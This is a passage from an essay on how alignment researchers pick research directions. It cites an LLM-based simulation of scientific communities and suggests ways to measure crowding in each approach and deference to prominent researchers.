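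In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate researchers, reviewers and funders over ten years. The researchers included "explorers", who moved into distant topics, "exploiters", who stuck to what they knew, and "cautious explorers", who often changed topics but stayed close to their expertise. Explorers had 30% of their papers accepted, cautious explorers 37% and exploiters 39%. By the tenth year, 41% of explorers were still active, compared with about 53% of the others.

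As a result, communities of mostly explorers covered more topics at first but fewer as time went on. Communities of mostly cautious explorers kept the widest range of topics over the ten years, and ended with 8.5 more active research directions than communities of mostly exploiters. No direction in the simulation is right or wrong, so the results can't show that variety led to better discoveries. They suggest that encouraging newcomers to try unusual ideas achieves little if nobody funds those newcomers after their first few rejections. That is a plausible risk for short programmes such as Refine.

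### What researchers could observe in alignment

The easiest condition to check is how many people already work on each approach. Following a leader into an approach helps most when the approach has slightly fewer people than it needs, and least when it is already crowded. Anyone could count staff, trainees and grants by approach, as MATS partly does for its own streams. Estimating how many people an approach needs is harder, but groups could report the smallest team that has produced a useful result. If three people with open models can make progress on an approach, there is only a weak case for a two-hundredth person to follow a leader into it.

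Observers can also fairly easily check whether prominent researchers publish their evidence or only their choices. Nanda's team listed the beliefs behind its change of strategy, so others can disagree with one of them and choose differently. If a famous group announces only that it has changed direction, newcomers learn little more than Ruth learned from Omar's choice. A training programme could test whether newcomers ignore their private beliefs by asking applicants to rate several research directions before and after telling them who the mentors are. If the ratings converged on the best-known mentors' directions, that would suggest deference, though applicants might also be changing their answers to improve their chances of a place.

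Some of the weaknesses that approaches share can be identified. A funder could use Arb Research's surveys to look for pairs of approaches that don't depend on the same assumption, but this would identify only assumptions that researchers have noticed and written down.

Nobody can yet measure how likely an approach is to work on much more capable systems, or how often a senior researcher is right about that. Following Varga could be very helpful if he is right 96% of the time and slightly harmful if he is right 70% of the time. No track record in alignment is long enough to distinguish between these two rates. The value of a second approach depends less on such estimates. In the ten-person example, even if B's chance with unlimited staff were 15% instead of 40%, moving one person from A to B would raise the chance of success from 50% to about 52%.
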